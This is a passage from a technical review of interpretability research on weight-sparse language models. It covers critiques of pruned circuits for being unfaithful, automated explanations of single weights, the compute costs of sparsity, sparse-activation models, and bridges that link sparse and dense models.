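Jacob Drori tested the pruned circuits more directly in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, published in February 2026. He did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, with Nick Turner and Jeff Wu as mentors. He was motivated partly by earlier research showing that a vision network with random weights could perform well without any training of its weights if the right parts were kept.

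He trained one dense and three weight-sparse two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. His code closely followed the original method, apart from the differences in sparsity schedule and activation limits described earlier. He then pruned the models for the tasks on pronouns, indirect objects and questions.

The original comparison of circuit sizes largely held up, as described earlier, and the circuits also looked interpretable. In the circuit for questions, an attention head attends more strongly to earlier words. Question words such as "do" add a positive value, and pronouns such as "you" add a negative one. The positive value therefore gets more weight in "do you", so the total suggests a question, while the negative value gets more weight in "you do". But Drori then found several ways in which pruned circuits can be misleading.

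He changed the pronoun task into a nonsense task, where the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of about 95% or more. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but a 30-node circuit would normally look like a success too.

This is less surprising given how many circuits are possible. Counted as before, a two-layer model with 1,024 channels has about 22,500 nodes, and so roughly $10^{98}$ possible sets of 30 nodes. Part of the nonsense circuit may also reflect what the model really computes, because the model needs to tell men's names from women's. Pruning would then only have to connect that information to the wrong words.

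In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word of the prompt to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit uses the same head but has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, although locating it is an important part of what the full model does.

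**Changed roles.** Some nodes behaved differently before and after pruning:

| Task | Node's behaviour in the pruned model | The same node in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Negative on women's names | Positive on men's names |
| Indirect objects | At the last token, positive if the first name is a woman's and negative if it is a man's | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
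| Questions | Negative on questions, about zero otherwise | At the end of a sentence, doesn't indicate whether it is a question |

The necessity test cannot detect this, because removing any of these nodes might harm the full model for a reason unrelated to the node's role in the circuit.

**Different answers on new prompts.** The prompts used for pruning on indirect objects always paired a man's name with a woman's. A circuit could therefore find the right pronoun either from the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The two rules differ only when both names have the same gender:

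| Prompt | Match the first name | Oppose the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged…" | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, peter urged…" | him | her (wrong) |

The full model with 3,072 channels gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must mostly have matched the pronoun to the first name. Drori pruned this model 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they used the wrong rule.

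Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would probably have prevented this failure. But a researcher would first have to notice the ambiguity, and natural text contains many like it. The variation between seeds is also a problem, because a single pruning run could lead a researcher to either explanation.

### How normalisation can help a small circuit

Drori also found a way that pruned circuits could be "cheating". Before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose that in the full model, twenty nodes each add 0.5 towards the right answer and the stream's size is 10. After division, the answer's score is 1. If pruning keeps only two of those nodes, they add 1 in total, but with most of the model switched off, the stream's size might also fall to 1. The score would then still be 1, so two nodes would appear to be enough to produce a score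 that takes twenty in the full model.

He prevented this by running the full model first and making the pruned model divide by the same numbers. In the example, the score would fall to 0.1. With this correction, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. It also helped the 3,072-channel model generalise to same-gender prompts, but it made the circuits from the 1,024-channel model generalise worse. He had tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so an unlucky choice could explain the difference.

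The comparison between sparse and dense models can depend on such details. *Sparse but Not Simpler* reports a test that held the normalisation fixed in a similar way. At equal fidelity, the share of nodes in the circuits was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher for four sparse vision transformers than for the dense model, though these models too were made sparse only after training. Drori suggests checking whether weight-sparse language models still have smaller circuits when the pruning method must also pass a faithfulness test, but no one appears to have published that comparison.

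### What the criticism covers

Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning algorithm and says his results reveal little about whether weight-sparse training itself is promising. He used zero ablation, which sets removed nodes to zero, in all of these tests, and now thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues used larger models and mean ablation, so the tests don't prove that their circuits have the same faults.

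Evidence that doesn't depend on pruning also supports two of those circuits. The explanation of the bracket circuit predicted mistakes that the full model then made, and the quote type channel in the string-closing circuit behaved as described across ordinary code. The remaining circuits, whose sizes make up the 16-fold comparison, have not been studied in this detail.

One commenter on the post, who refers to "our experiments" and may have worked on the original study, called the evidence on changed roles and attention patterns "very crisp". They were surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite, and wondered what would happen in models trained without normalisation. Another commenter asked whether the random-network results were just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can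 learn well. Drori replied that those subnetworks still need training, whereas the results he cited only involve choosing which parts of the network to keep, and the commenter accepted the correction.

The most detailed reply came from a researcher working on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler components. Their team had seen similar problems when pruning. They suspected that pruning can produce almost any result by removing nodes whose effects normally cancel, as with the two nodes that respond to a man's name.

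They address this by testing a circuit against an adversary, a second optimisation that searches for the combination of pruned nodes that raises the loss most when switched back on. In the example, it would restore the node that lowers the score, and the circuit would stop working. A circuit that still works under this test doesn't depend on keeping particular pruned nodes switched off. The adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise on single inputs, so the team makes it choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs.

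*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) built this idea into a method for decomposing an ordinary language model with 67 million parameters. In a post with the same title, the team says that adversarial testing seemed important for finding the nodes that really mattered, and that this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. Nobody seems to have applied the test to the original weight-sparse circuits.

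Other interpretability methods can also produce explanations that reach the right output through the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders whose units can write to several later layers. In a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

### Testing single weights in the intact model

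In their July 2026 study of single weights, introduced earlier, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model, rather than pruning it, and measure the effect on ordinary text.

For each weight, their software ranks the positions in a sample of text by how much the predictions change, and selects those that account for 90% of the total change. It gives these positions, with up to eight tokens of context on either side, to Gemini 3 Flash, which writes 100 candidate Python functions. Each function $f$ answers true or false at every position. Two checks measure its quality:

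$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{C_f-C_{\text{full}}}{C_{\text{off}}-C_{\text{full}}},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{C_{\neg f}-C_{\text{full}}}{C_{\text{off}}-C_{\text{full}}}$$

$C_{\text{full}}$ is the loss of the intact model, and $C_{\text{off}}$ is the loss without the weight. $C_f$ is the loss with the weight active only where the function is true, and $C_{\neg f}$ is the loss with it active only where the function is false. Under the limits given earlier, a function passes if it has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and is true at no more than half of all positions. A function that picked positions at random could not pass. If it were true at 40% of positions, for example, its recovery would be about 0.4 and its inverse about 0.6.

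Removing one weight from the OpenAI coding model raises the loss by 0.00042. The function for this weight is true when the current token is `import` or `from`. The function has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, so nearly all of the weight's effect occurs at those two words.

The software keeps the best of the 100 functions. The strictest measure tests it on ten new samples of text and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high:

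| Model | Same text (%) | One new sample (%) | Reliable across ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI coding model, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| SimpleStories, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| SimpleStories, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Pythia-70m is a small language model trained on general text, and the SimpleStories models are Drori's. The percentages are for a random sample of nonzero weights in the MLP layers. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a version of the study for the ICML conference, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These ranges match the results on one new sample. The July abstract's range for sparse models, 12–31%, matches none of these measures.

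The advantage of the sparse models is more certain than the exact percentages. Using other language models to write the functions changed the rates by up to about 30 points but did not change the order of the four models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of the parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but that majority includes the weights that are zero. In a model with 99% zeros, explaining 15% of the remaining weights adds only 0.15 percentage points to the total.

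### How far this answers Drori's objection

Pruning can't have produced these descriptions, because the other weights stay in place and the text isn't limited to one task. Weights in Drori's own sparse model also passed the test. At least some weights therefore have narrow, stable roles in the intact model, which answers the worry that the parts of a weight-sparse model appear to have clear roles only because pruning gave them new ones.

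In the string-closing circuit, one weight leading into the single-quote neuron scored 0.98 and another scored 0.34. The score is the lower of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Another weight in the circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while a string is still open. For this weight, a function of the current token alone scored at best −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. When the function could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the score rose to 0.83.

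The study tests weights one at a time, so it can't show that any complete circuit is right. It can also miss a mechanism that has a backup, because if two weights do the same job, removing either one may have little effect. The language model's functions describe only nearby tokens, so they could not easily express, for example, that a phrase refers to a person.

Much about a single neuron can remain unexplained, even in a sparse model. One neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and has 86 nonzero incoming weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the 20 with the largest effects. Six increase the neuron's activity on speech verbs, three reduce it on words such as "thought" and "believed", and most of the other 11 respond to punctuation. Some of these descriptions are below the passing score, and the remaining 66 weights had effects too small to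 measure reliably. A full account would also have to explain how all these inputs combine.

### An exact program and an approximate circuit

The Python extracted from a Transformer Program doesn't need tests of this kind, because it is the hard model rewritten as code. If the converter works correctly, the code and the hard model have the same variables with the same values on every possible input. A pruned circuit only has to reach a chosen loss on one task, and even on that task, its intermediate values may differ from the full model's.

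This guarantee covers the hard model but not the soft model it came from, which may behave quite differently. It also doesn't cover a person's summary of the code, which can leave out details such as the exception for position 9 in the in-context model. But anyone can find such a mistake by reading the relevant line of code.

Researchers could also describe a weight-sparse model exactly by listing all its nonzero weights, but the list would be far too long to read. Pruning makes the description short enough by leaving out nearly all of those weights. To check the pruned circuit, a researcher has to decide whether to hold the removed nodes at zero, at their averages, at values from other text, or at values an adversary chooses. The same circuit can pass under one choice and fail under another.

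## What weight sparsity costs and how far it could scale

Pretraining loss serves as the measure of capability here and average circuit size as the measure of interpretability, and lower is better for both. To find out how the two are related, Gao and colleagues varied the models' width, their number of nonzero weights (L0) and the amount of training data:

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
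|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Higher | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training data | Lower | Generally larger |

A model's total size counts every weight, including the zeros, while L0 counts only the nonzero weights. The best available combinations of loss and circuit size form the capability-interpretability frontier. Changing L0 moves a model along this frontier, so developers must trade capability against smaller circuits. Making the model wider at the same L0 improves the frontier, which is why OpenAI could report increasingly capable models with increasingly simple circuits.

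Widening the model improves both measures, but it takes more compute because the training code calculates a gradient for every possible connection.

More training data, however, made the circuits worse. This matters for scaling because developers usually make language models more capable by increasing both their size and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues don't explain the result. One plausible reason is that a model with a fixed number of connections has to fit more knowledge into them as it learns, so more of them serve several functions. The finding covers training on at most 35 billion tokens and might not hold for much wider models.

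Increasing width also has not yet solved the problem of keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues say this remains a challenge, though they give no exact threshold. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists it as an open difficulty, along with the cost of training.

### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run.

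Much of this compute goes into multiplying by zero. If only 1 in 1,000 of a model's 400 million weights is nonzero, then 400,000 weights affect its output, but ordinary GPU code multiplies by all 400 million. Both the training method and the hardware make it hard to skip the zeros.

In training, each weight matrix requires three multiplications of about the same size, to calculate the layer's output, the gradient for its input and the gradient for its weights. Software could skip the zeros when calculating the output and the input gradient, because both use the sparse weights. The weight gradient is the product of two dense matrices, with an entry for every possible connection. Training needs these entries to decide which absent connections to bring back. Even if the other two multiplications took no time, the weight gradient would limit the speed-up to a factor of three.

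Memory is a similar problem, because AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, including those that are currently zero. At four bytes per number, 400 million weights and their averages take up 4.8 gigabytes. The 400,000 nonzero weights and their averages would need only 4.8 megabytes, plus a record of their positions. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important averages, but this made training noticeably worse unless they kept a large number.

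They suggest a remedy for each of the main inefficiencies in training:

| Source of the cost | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Dead neurons, which use compute but do nothing | Give them new starting weights |
| A gradient for every possible connection | Approximate the choice of connections, or spread the work over many steps |
| Running averages for every possible connection | Keep fewer averages, or use an optimiser that needs less memory |
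| A long dense phase at the start of training | Reach the target sparsity within the first few steps |
| Slow selection of the largest values | Search for a cut-off value instead of sorting |

A faster way to select the largest values already works. The models make this selection constantly, to zero weights and to limit activations, and standard software does it by sorting. It is much faster to guess a cut-off, count how many values exceed it, and adjust the guess until the count is right. An approximate selection would be faster still, but the method has to be chosen carefully. One approximate method divided the weights into groups that happened to line up with the rows of the matrix, which imposed an unintended pattern and harmed training.

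Gao and colleagues consider the problems with gradients, running averages and the dense phase tractable, but they left most of them unsolved because the fixes would have made their code harder to experiment with. They say they are unlikely to be able to scale up drastically without more work on such problems.

### Scattered weights on a GPU

The hardware problem comes from the positions of the nonzero weights. Nvidia's widely used H100 GPU does nearly all its matrix multiplication in specialised units called Tensor Cores, which can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. Its general-purpose CUDA cores can perform about 60 trillion.

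Tensor Cores are fast because they work on whole blocks of neighbouring numbers. The chip copies each block from its main memory and multiplies it. A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries, but only about 33 would be nonzero in the sparsest models, so nearly all the chip's work would be moving and multiplying zeros. It can't simply gather the nonzero weights, because they are in irregular positions and each has to be multiplied by a different part of the input.

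CUDA cores can handle scattered weights, but their peak speed is about 16 times slower. At peak speed, skipping the zeros would make them faster overall once fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. But Gao and colleagues found that CUDA cores were faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers also takes time. Their sparsest models are well below 1%, so CUDA cores could considerably speed up the calculations that use sparse weights.

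Another option is a pattern that recent Nvidia chips support directly, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the chip stores only the nonzero values along with their original positions, which it uses to pick the matching numbers from the input. This can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually gained less. It also does little for extreme sparsity. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the chip still processes 500 slots for every 1,000 weights, and 499 of them hold zeros.

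The pattern is also awkward to use in training. The groups of four have to run in the direction in which the chip adds up products. Calculating the input gradient uses the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the groups run the wrong way. Software has to prepare a second packed version of the weights at every training step, because the weights keep changing.

Better software can make irregular sparsity faster in some settings. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for H100s that its developers describe as the first to beat dense multiplication on modern GPUs of this kind. With half the weights at zero, it was on average 3.9 times as fast as an established method that uses CUDA cores. But the tests covered only small-batch text generation, in models with 50% to 70% of their weights at zero rather than 99% or more. The method doesn't help with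 the dense gradients in training.

Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models can never use a chip as efficiently as dense ones. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need wiring that could send any weight to any arithmetic unit, and this wiring takes up space that a dense chip can fill with more arithmetic units.

This argument is convincing about the compute needed for each useful multiplication, but it doesn't address the total. A weight-sparse model with very few nonzero weights also needs very few useful multiplications. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, so it is unclear how much would remain if every fixable inefficiency were fixed. According to the paper's main text, weight-sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and training interpretable frontier models this way will be infeasible.

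Combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts could partly solve this problem by letting the model have more nonzero weights in total without using them all at once. Gao and colleagues hope this would help with interpretability as well as speed, because fewer weights would interact on any given token. Another partial solution, covered in the next section, is to train sparse models that explain parts of existing dense ones.

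### The price of a readable GPT-3

Gao and colleagues described their main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size when they announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They don't aim to replace frontier models, but they suggested that understanding even a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition.

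A rough estimate of the compute this would take can start from GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. Training a dense model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which gives $3.15\times10^{23}$ operations (FLOP), almost exactly the published figure of $3.14\times10^{23}$. The table multiplies that figure by several possible compute multipliers for sparsity. For comparison, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is one of the largest published estimates for any model.

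| Cost relative to a dense model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the Grok 4 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.1\times10^{23}$ | 0.06% |
| 100 | $3.1\times10^{25}$ | 6% |
| 1,000 | $3.1\times10^{26}$ | 63% |
| 10,000 | $3.1\times10^{27}$ | 630% |

If a readable GPT-3 needed 100 times the compute of the original, training it would take slightly less compute than Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. At 1,000 times, it would take about as much as one of the largest models of 2025. Companies rarely publish figures for newer models, some of which have probably used more. A leading AI company could therefore probably afford to train a readable GPT-3, but at the upper end it would have to spend what it normally spends only on a flagship product, for a model with the abilities of 2020.

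The estimate assumes that the ratio of sparse to dense compute stays the same as models grow, and there is no evidence for that. Gao and colleagues based their range on models that are tiny compared with GPT-3. If that ratio rises with scale, the last row of the table might be closer to the truth. But developers can now match GPT-3 with much less compute than OpenAI needed in 2020, and some of those improvements might carry over to sparse models.

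The estimate also leaves out the compute needed to interpret the model. The pruning described earlier took 5,120 runs to cover 20 simple tasks in one model, and the model has to process many examples in each run. Since weight-sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to run as dense ones, studying a large one could itself require a lot of compute.

The money would not guarantee a readable model either. If a sparse model could match GPT-3 with 1% as many nonzero weights, it would still have 1.75 billion, well over ten times the "tens of millions" at which interpretability becomes hard to preserve. Gao's post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes a more modest near-term target of building an interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, and using the lessons to build an interpretable GPT-2.

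### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

A design that takes less compute than weight sparsity limits how many neurons are active and leaves the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models with five layers and 256 channels on simple children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the eight most active can affect the output at any token. Gao and colleagues also limit activations, but they keep a quarter of the values.

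To measure how readable the neurons are, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 at random. For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described the texts that activated it most. Using only that description, the model then predicted whether each of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Accuracy of the descriptions |
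|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse activations | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The third row shows that width alone explains only a small part of the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found that each responded to a specific concept, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

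They trained 35 models with different widths and limits on activity, and found that a simple power law described the loss well:

$$\mathcal L(M,K)=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

Reducing $K$, the number of MLP neurons that can be active, from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%. Making $M$, the number of MLP neurons per channel, 2.3 times as large cancels this out, because $M$ has a stronger effect on the loss than $K$.

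That ratio understates the overhead of sparsity, because a limit of 64 active neurons is already strict. The main model has eight times as many MLP neurons as a fully dense model with the same loss. It has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest, although it could then skip the rest when it writes to the residual stream. Its MLPs would therefore need roughly four to eight times as many multiplications as the dense model's. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models already expand their MLPs by similar factors without a proportional increase in compute, and they see this as a possible route to larger interpretable models.

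Four to eight is far less than 100 to 1,000, but each neuron in the Sparse Transformer still reads all 256 channels, so its connections are as dense as those in an ordinary model.

Korznikov and colleagues found very small circuits, but each explains one prediction, whereas a circuit in Gao and colleagues' work has to handle every prompt in a task. For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. Across 15 further prompts, 14 circuits reached that level within 50 neurons, with a median of 12. Korznikov and colleagues found these circuits by searching for neurons that reproduced the answer while all others were set to zero, so the doubts about pruned circuits apply here too.

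An experiment with one layer of the main model shows that readability requires extra width. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with an eighth as many neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined roughly 150 of the sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

The power law comes from five-layer models trained on very simple text, all with the same random seed, so applying it to large language models would be risky. The widest and sparsest model also had 22.9% dead neurons, even though the training code regularly restarted inactive ones. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that models this small can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. The work suggests that making neurons readable may require only modest trade-offs, but it doesn't suggest the same for circuits.

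### Whether complex behaviour has small circuits

Cost would matter less if there were good reason to expect a large sparse model to be understandable. In a comment on the announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, asked how the method could scale to larger circuits, since "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions" would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

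The published results support his concern. Even for simple choices between two Python tokens, circuits in weight-sparse models typically average hundreds or thousands of edges. Gao and colleagues expect "extremely large and complicated circuits" for complex behaviour in more capable models, even on optimistic assumptions. They also accept that such models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

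Another reason goals are harder to study is that pruning needs a set of prompts with known right answers, and nobody has such a set for a model's goals. Finding a small circuit would not establish what those goals are either, because pruning has more ways to find a misleading circuit in a larger network.

Gao's case for optimism rests partly on recent progress. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. These heads had 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in total, and the explanation left out the MLPs. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that weight-sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison favours sparse models, because the older circuit came from an existing model and the newer ones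 from models built to be readable. He also says that random neurons and connections in the sparse models are much less interpretable than those in the published circuits.

He also hopes that circuits contain recurring motifs. Researchers could then identify a motif in a small model and recognise it in a larger one instead of starting again. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, and that their losses on individual tokens are about as similar as those of two dense models trained with different seeds. This is only weak evidence for shared circuits, since some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

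More width might also separate the concepts that still share nodes. Gao and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can have millions of units, while their own models have only thousands of channels. But widening a model from 2,048 channels to a million would give each weight matrix about 240,000 times as many entries, and the current training method would compute a gradient for all of them. Gao and colleagues also suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, in which case more width would not remove it.

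Pessimists doubt that the goal makes sense. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than molecule by molecule or neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, with its terabytes of weights, to a paragraph. A short explanation would also have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

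They wrote this before OpenAI published its sparse models. The explanation of the bracket circuit correctly predicted two unusual failures, which makes it a small counterexample to the point about unusual cases, but it covers only one choice between two tokens. The argument about size is harder to answer, though it applies less to a long, well-organised description that people could consult one part at a time, as engineers do with large software systems.

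One commenter on Gao's post thought that even this was unattainable, because being certain of an answer about one part of a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else that could change it. Such interactions are a practical problem, since models sometimes compensate when researchers remove a component, and some attention heads work against the answer that others support. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change of direction by a whole team, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards methods it can test on practical problems.

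### Letting software read the circuits

If complex behaviour does have large circuits, people will need software to read them. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to automated interpretability is a lack of good basic units to describe, and that sparse circuits could supply them. A language model can describe a neuron with 15 inputs more easily than one with thousands. Some commenters on Gao's post hoped that AI systems could do much of the work.

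The best evidence so far comes from the single-weight study described earlier, where automated descriptions held up much more often for sparse models than for dense ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied single weights partly because this lets the method cover weights that belong to no known circuit. They hope to apply similar methods to frontier models if researchers find a way to divide dense weights into meaningful parts.

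Their approach would take a lot of compute at scale. It writes 100 candidate descriptions for each weight and tests each one on a sample of text. Covering all 14.8 million nonzero weights in the largest model that Gao and colleagues compared would take 1.48 billion candidates, and that model is tiny compared with GPT-3. To use less compute, a method could write fewer candidates or start with the weights that matter most, which were also easier to explain.

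Software would also have to combine the descriptions into an account of a whole behaviour, and no one has shown that this works for a large weight-sparse circuit. People could not check such an account edge by edge, but they could test it by predicting how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs and then running the model, as Gao and colleagues did with the bracket circuit.

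## Getting readable circuits from ordinary dense models

The models people most want to understand already exist, and they are dense. Gao has said that having to pretrain a new model to make it readable is a drawback of weight sparsity, not its aim. Gao and colleagues call this requirement a "critical disadvantage" because weight-sparse models take so much compute to train and run. They therefore also tried training a weight-sparse model to match a dense one layer by layer, so that the sparse model's circuits might help explain the dense model.

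### Bridges between two models

One method trains a weight-sparse model alongside a dense model that has already been trained. Learned maps called bridges translate between the two models' residual streams. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer, so a pair of four-layer models has eight.

Each bridge has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the dense model's stream by a learned matrix and keeps only the largest values to predict the sparse model's stream at the same point. The decoder uses another learned matrix to translate the sparse stream back into the dense one. A bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose units are the channels of a second working model. An ordinary sparse autoencoder only provides a dictionary of features, but here the sparse model's weights also show how the features in one layer produce those in the next.

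Training minimises the usual next-token loss plus three others. The reconstruction loss measures how well each bridge translates in both directions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_i\Bigl[\text{NMSE}\bigl(f_i(h^{d}_i),\,h^{s}_i\bigr)+\text{NMSE}\bigl(g_i(h^{s}_i),\,h^{d}_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $h^d_i$ and $h^s_i$ are the dense and sparse streams at bridge $i$, $f_i$ is the encoder and $g_i$ is the decoder. NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the correct values.

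A translation can have a low average error and still lose a weak signal that later layers need, such as the type of an opening quote. The other two losses therefore test the translations in mixed runs, which begin in one model and finish in the other:

- **Dense to sparse:** the dense model runs as far as bridge $i$, the encoder translates its stream, and the sparse model finishes the run.
- **Sparse to dense:** the sparse model runs as far as bridge $i$, the decoder translates its stream, and the dense model finishes.

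Both losses compare the result with the dense model's own prediction $y^d$. They use the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$\mathcal L_{d\to s}=\sum_i\text{KL}\bigl(y^d,\,S_i(f_i(h^d_i))\bigr),\qquad \mathcal L_{s\to d}=\sum_i\text{KL}\bigl(y^d,\,D_i(g_i(h^s_i))\bigr)$$

$S_i$ and $D_i$ are the parts of the sparse and dense models after bridge $i$. The first loss is low only if the rest of the sparse model can complete the dense model's computation. The second is low only if the sparse model has already computed what the rest of the dense model needs.

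Ideally, a run could switch between the models at any layer, any number of times. With eight attention and MLP layers, that would allow 256 combinations. Gao and colleagues train only on runs that switch once, which they describe as a first-order approximation.

### Steering a dense model through a sparse one

If the two models really correspond, changing a readable channel in the sparse model should show how to change the same property in the dense one. To test this, Gao and colleagues pruned a bridged sparse model for one task and picked a channel from the circuit that seemed important and had a clear meaning. They measured the channel's value on two contrasting prompts, $a_t$ on the actual prompt and $a'_t$ on the other, at each token $t$. They then changed the dense model's activations by

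$$\Delta_t=s\,\rho\,(a'_t-a_t)\,g_c$$

The vector $g_c$ is the decoder's row for that channel, $\rho$ corrects for the different scales of the two streams, and $s$ is the steering strength, from 0 to 1. Suppose a channel is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote. With $s = 0.5$, steering a double-quoted prompt towards a single quote subtracts one copy of the scaled row.

The first experiment used the string-closing task, with a four-layer dense model and a four-layer sparse model. The sparse model's circuit resembled the one described earlier. When the researchers steered the sparse model's quote type channel just before the last attention layer, the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote rose steeply.

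The second experiment used the same dense model with another bridged sparse model. The task was to choose between a colon and a new line after `while True` or `return True`. One channel before the last MLP layer was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and steered this channel towards its value for `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quote had in the first experiment. They interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's information about how the line should end.

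These results show that a bridge can find directions that matter to a dense model, but not that the dense model computes the quote type with the same neurons and connections as the sparse circuit, or with equivalent ones. Researchers can often change a model's answer without a sparse model, using the difference between the model's own activations on two contrasting prompts. A stricter test would use the sparse circuit to predict something new about the dense model, such as which of its heads copies the quote type. Two hand-picked channels tested on one small dense model are also little evidence of how often the method would work.

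Bridging a whole frontier model would take far too much compute, so Gao and colleagues propose bridging only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They don't expect this to explain the whole model, but they think it could support safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The proposal would need training examples that cover the behaviour, and these are harder to get for deception than for closing quotes. A sparse model trained only on known kinds of deception may have no circuit for an unfamiliar kind. It might also learn a shortcut that works on the narrow data, although the losses on mixed runs should make this less likely.

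### Similar mistakes, possibly different circuits

Bridges would be more convincing if sparse and dense models also computed in similar ways when trained separately. The main evidence that they do is the correlation between their losses on individual tokens, mentioned in the previous section.

That evidence is indirect. Almost any competent model will predict `np` after `import numpy as`, and no model can reliably predict what a programmer will call a new variable, so models with quite different circuits would agree in both cases.

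A bridged pair can't settle whether sparse and dense models share a circuit motif either, since its training explicitly pushes the sparse model to match the dense one. To confirm a shared motif, researchers would still have to find it in the dense model's own weights. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridged models to study superposition and interference weights in dense models.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

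Some researchers have tried to read dense models without training a restricted model. Huang and colleagues rewrite small standard transformers as programs in D-RASP, a version of RASP. D-RASP starts with two one-hot variables, `token` and `pos`, much as a Transformer Program does.

The translation works by expressing attention scores in terms of tokens and positions instead of residual channels. In the first layer, the stream at position $i$ is $Et_i+Pp_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the one-hot token and position, and $E$ and $P$ are the learned embedding matrices. If $M$ combines a head's query and key weights, its score for positions $i$ and $j$ splits into four parts:

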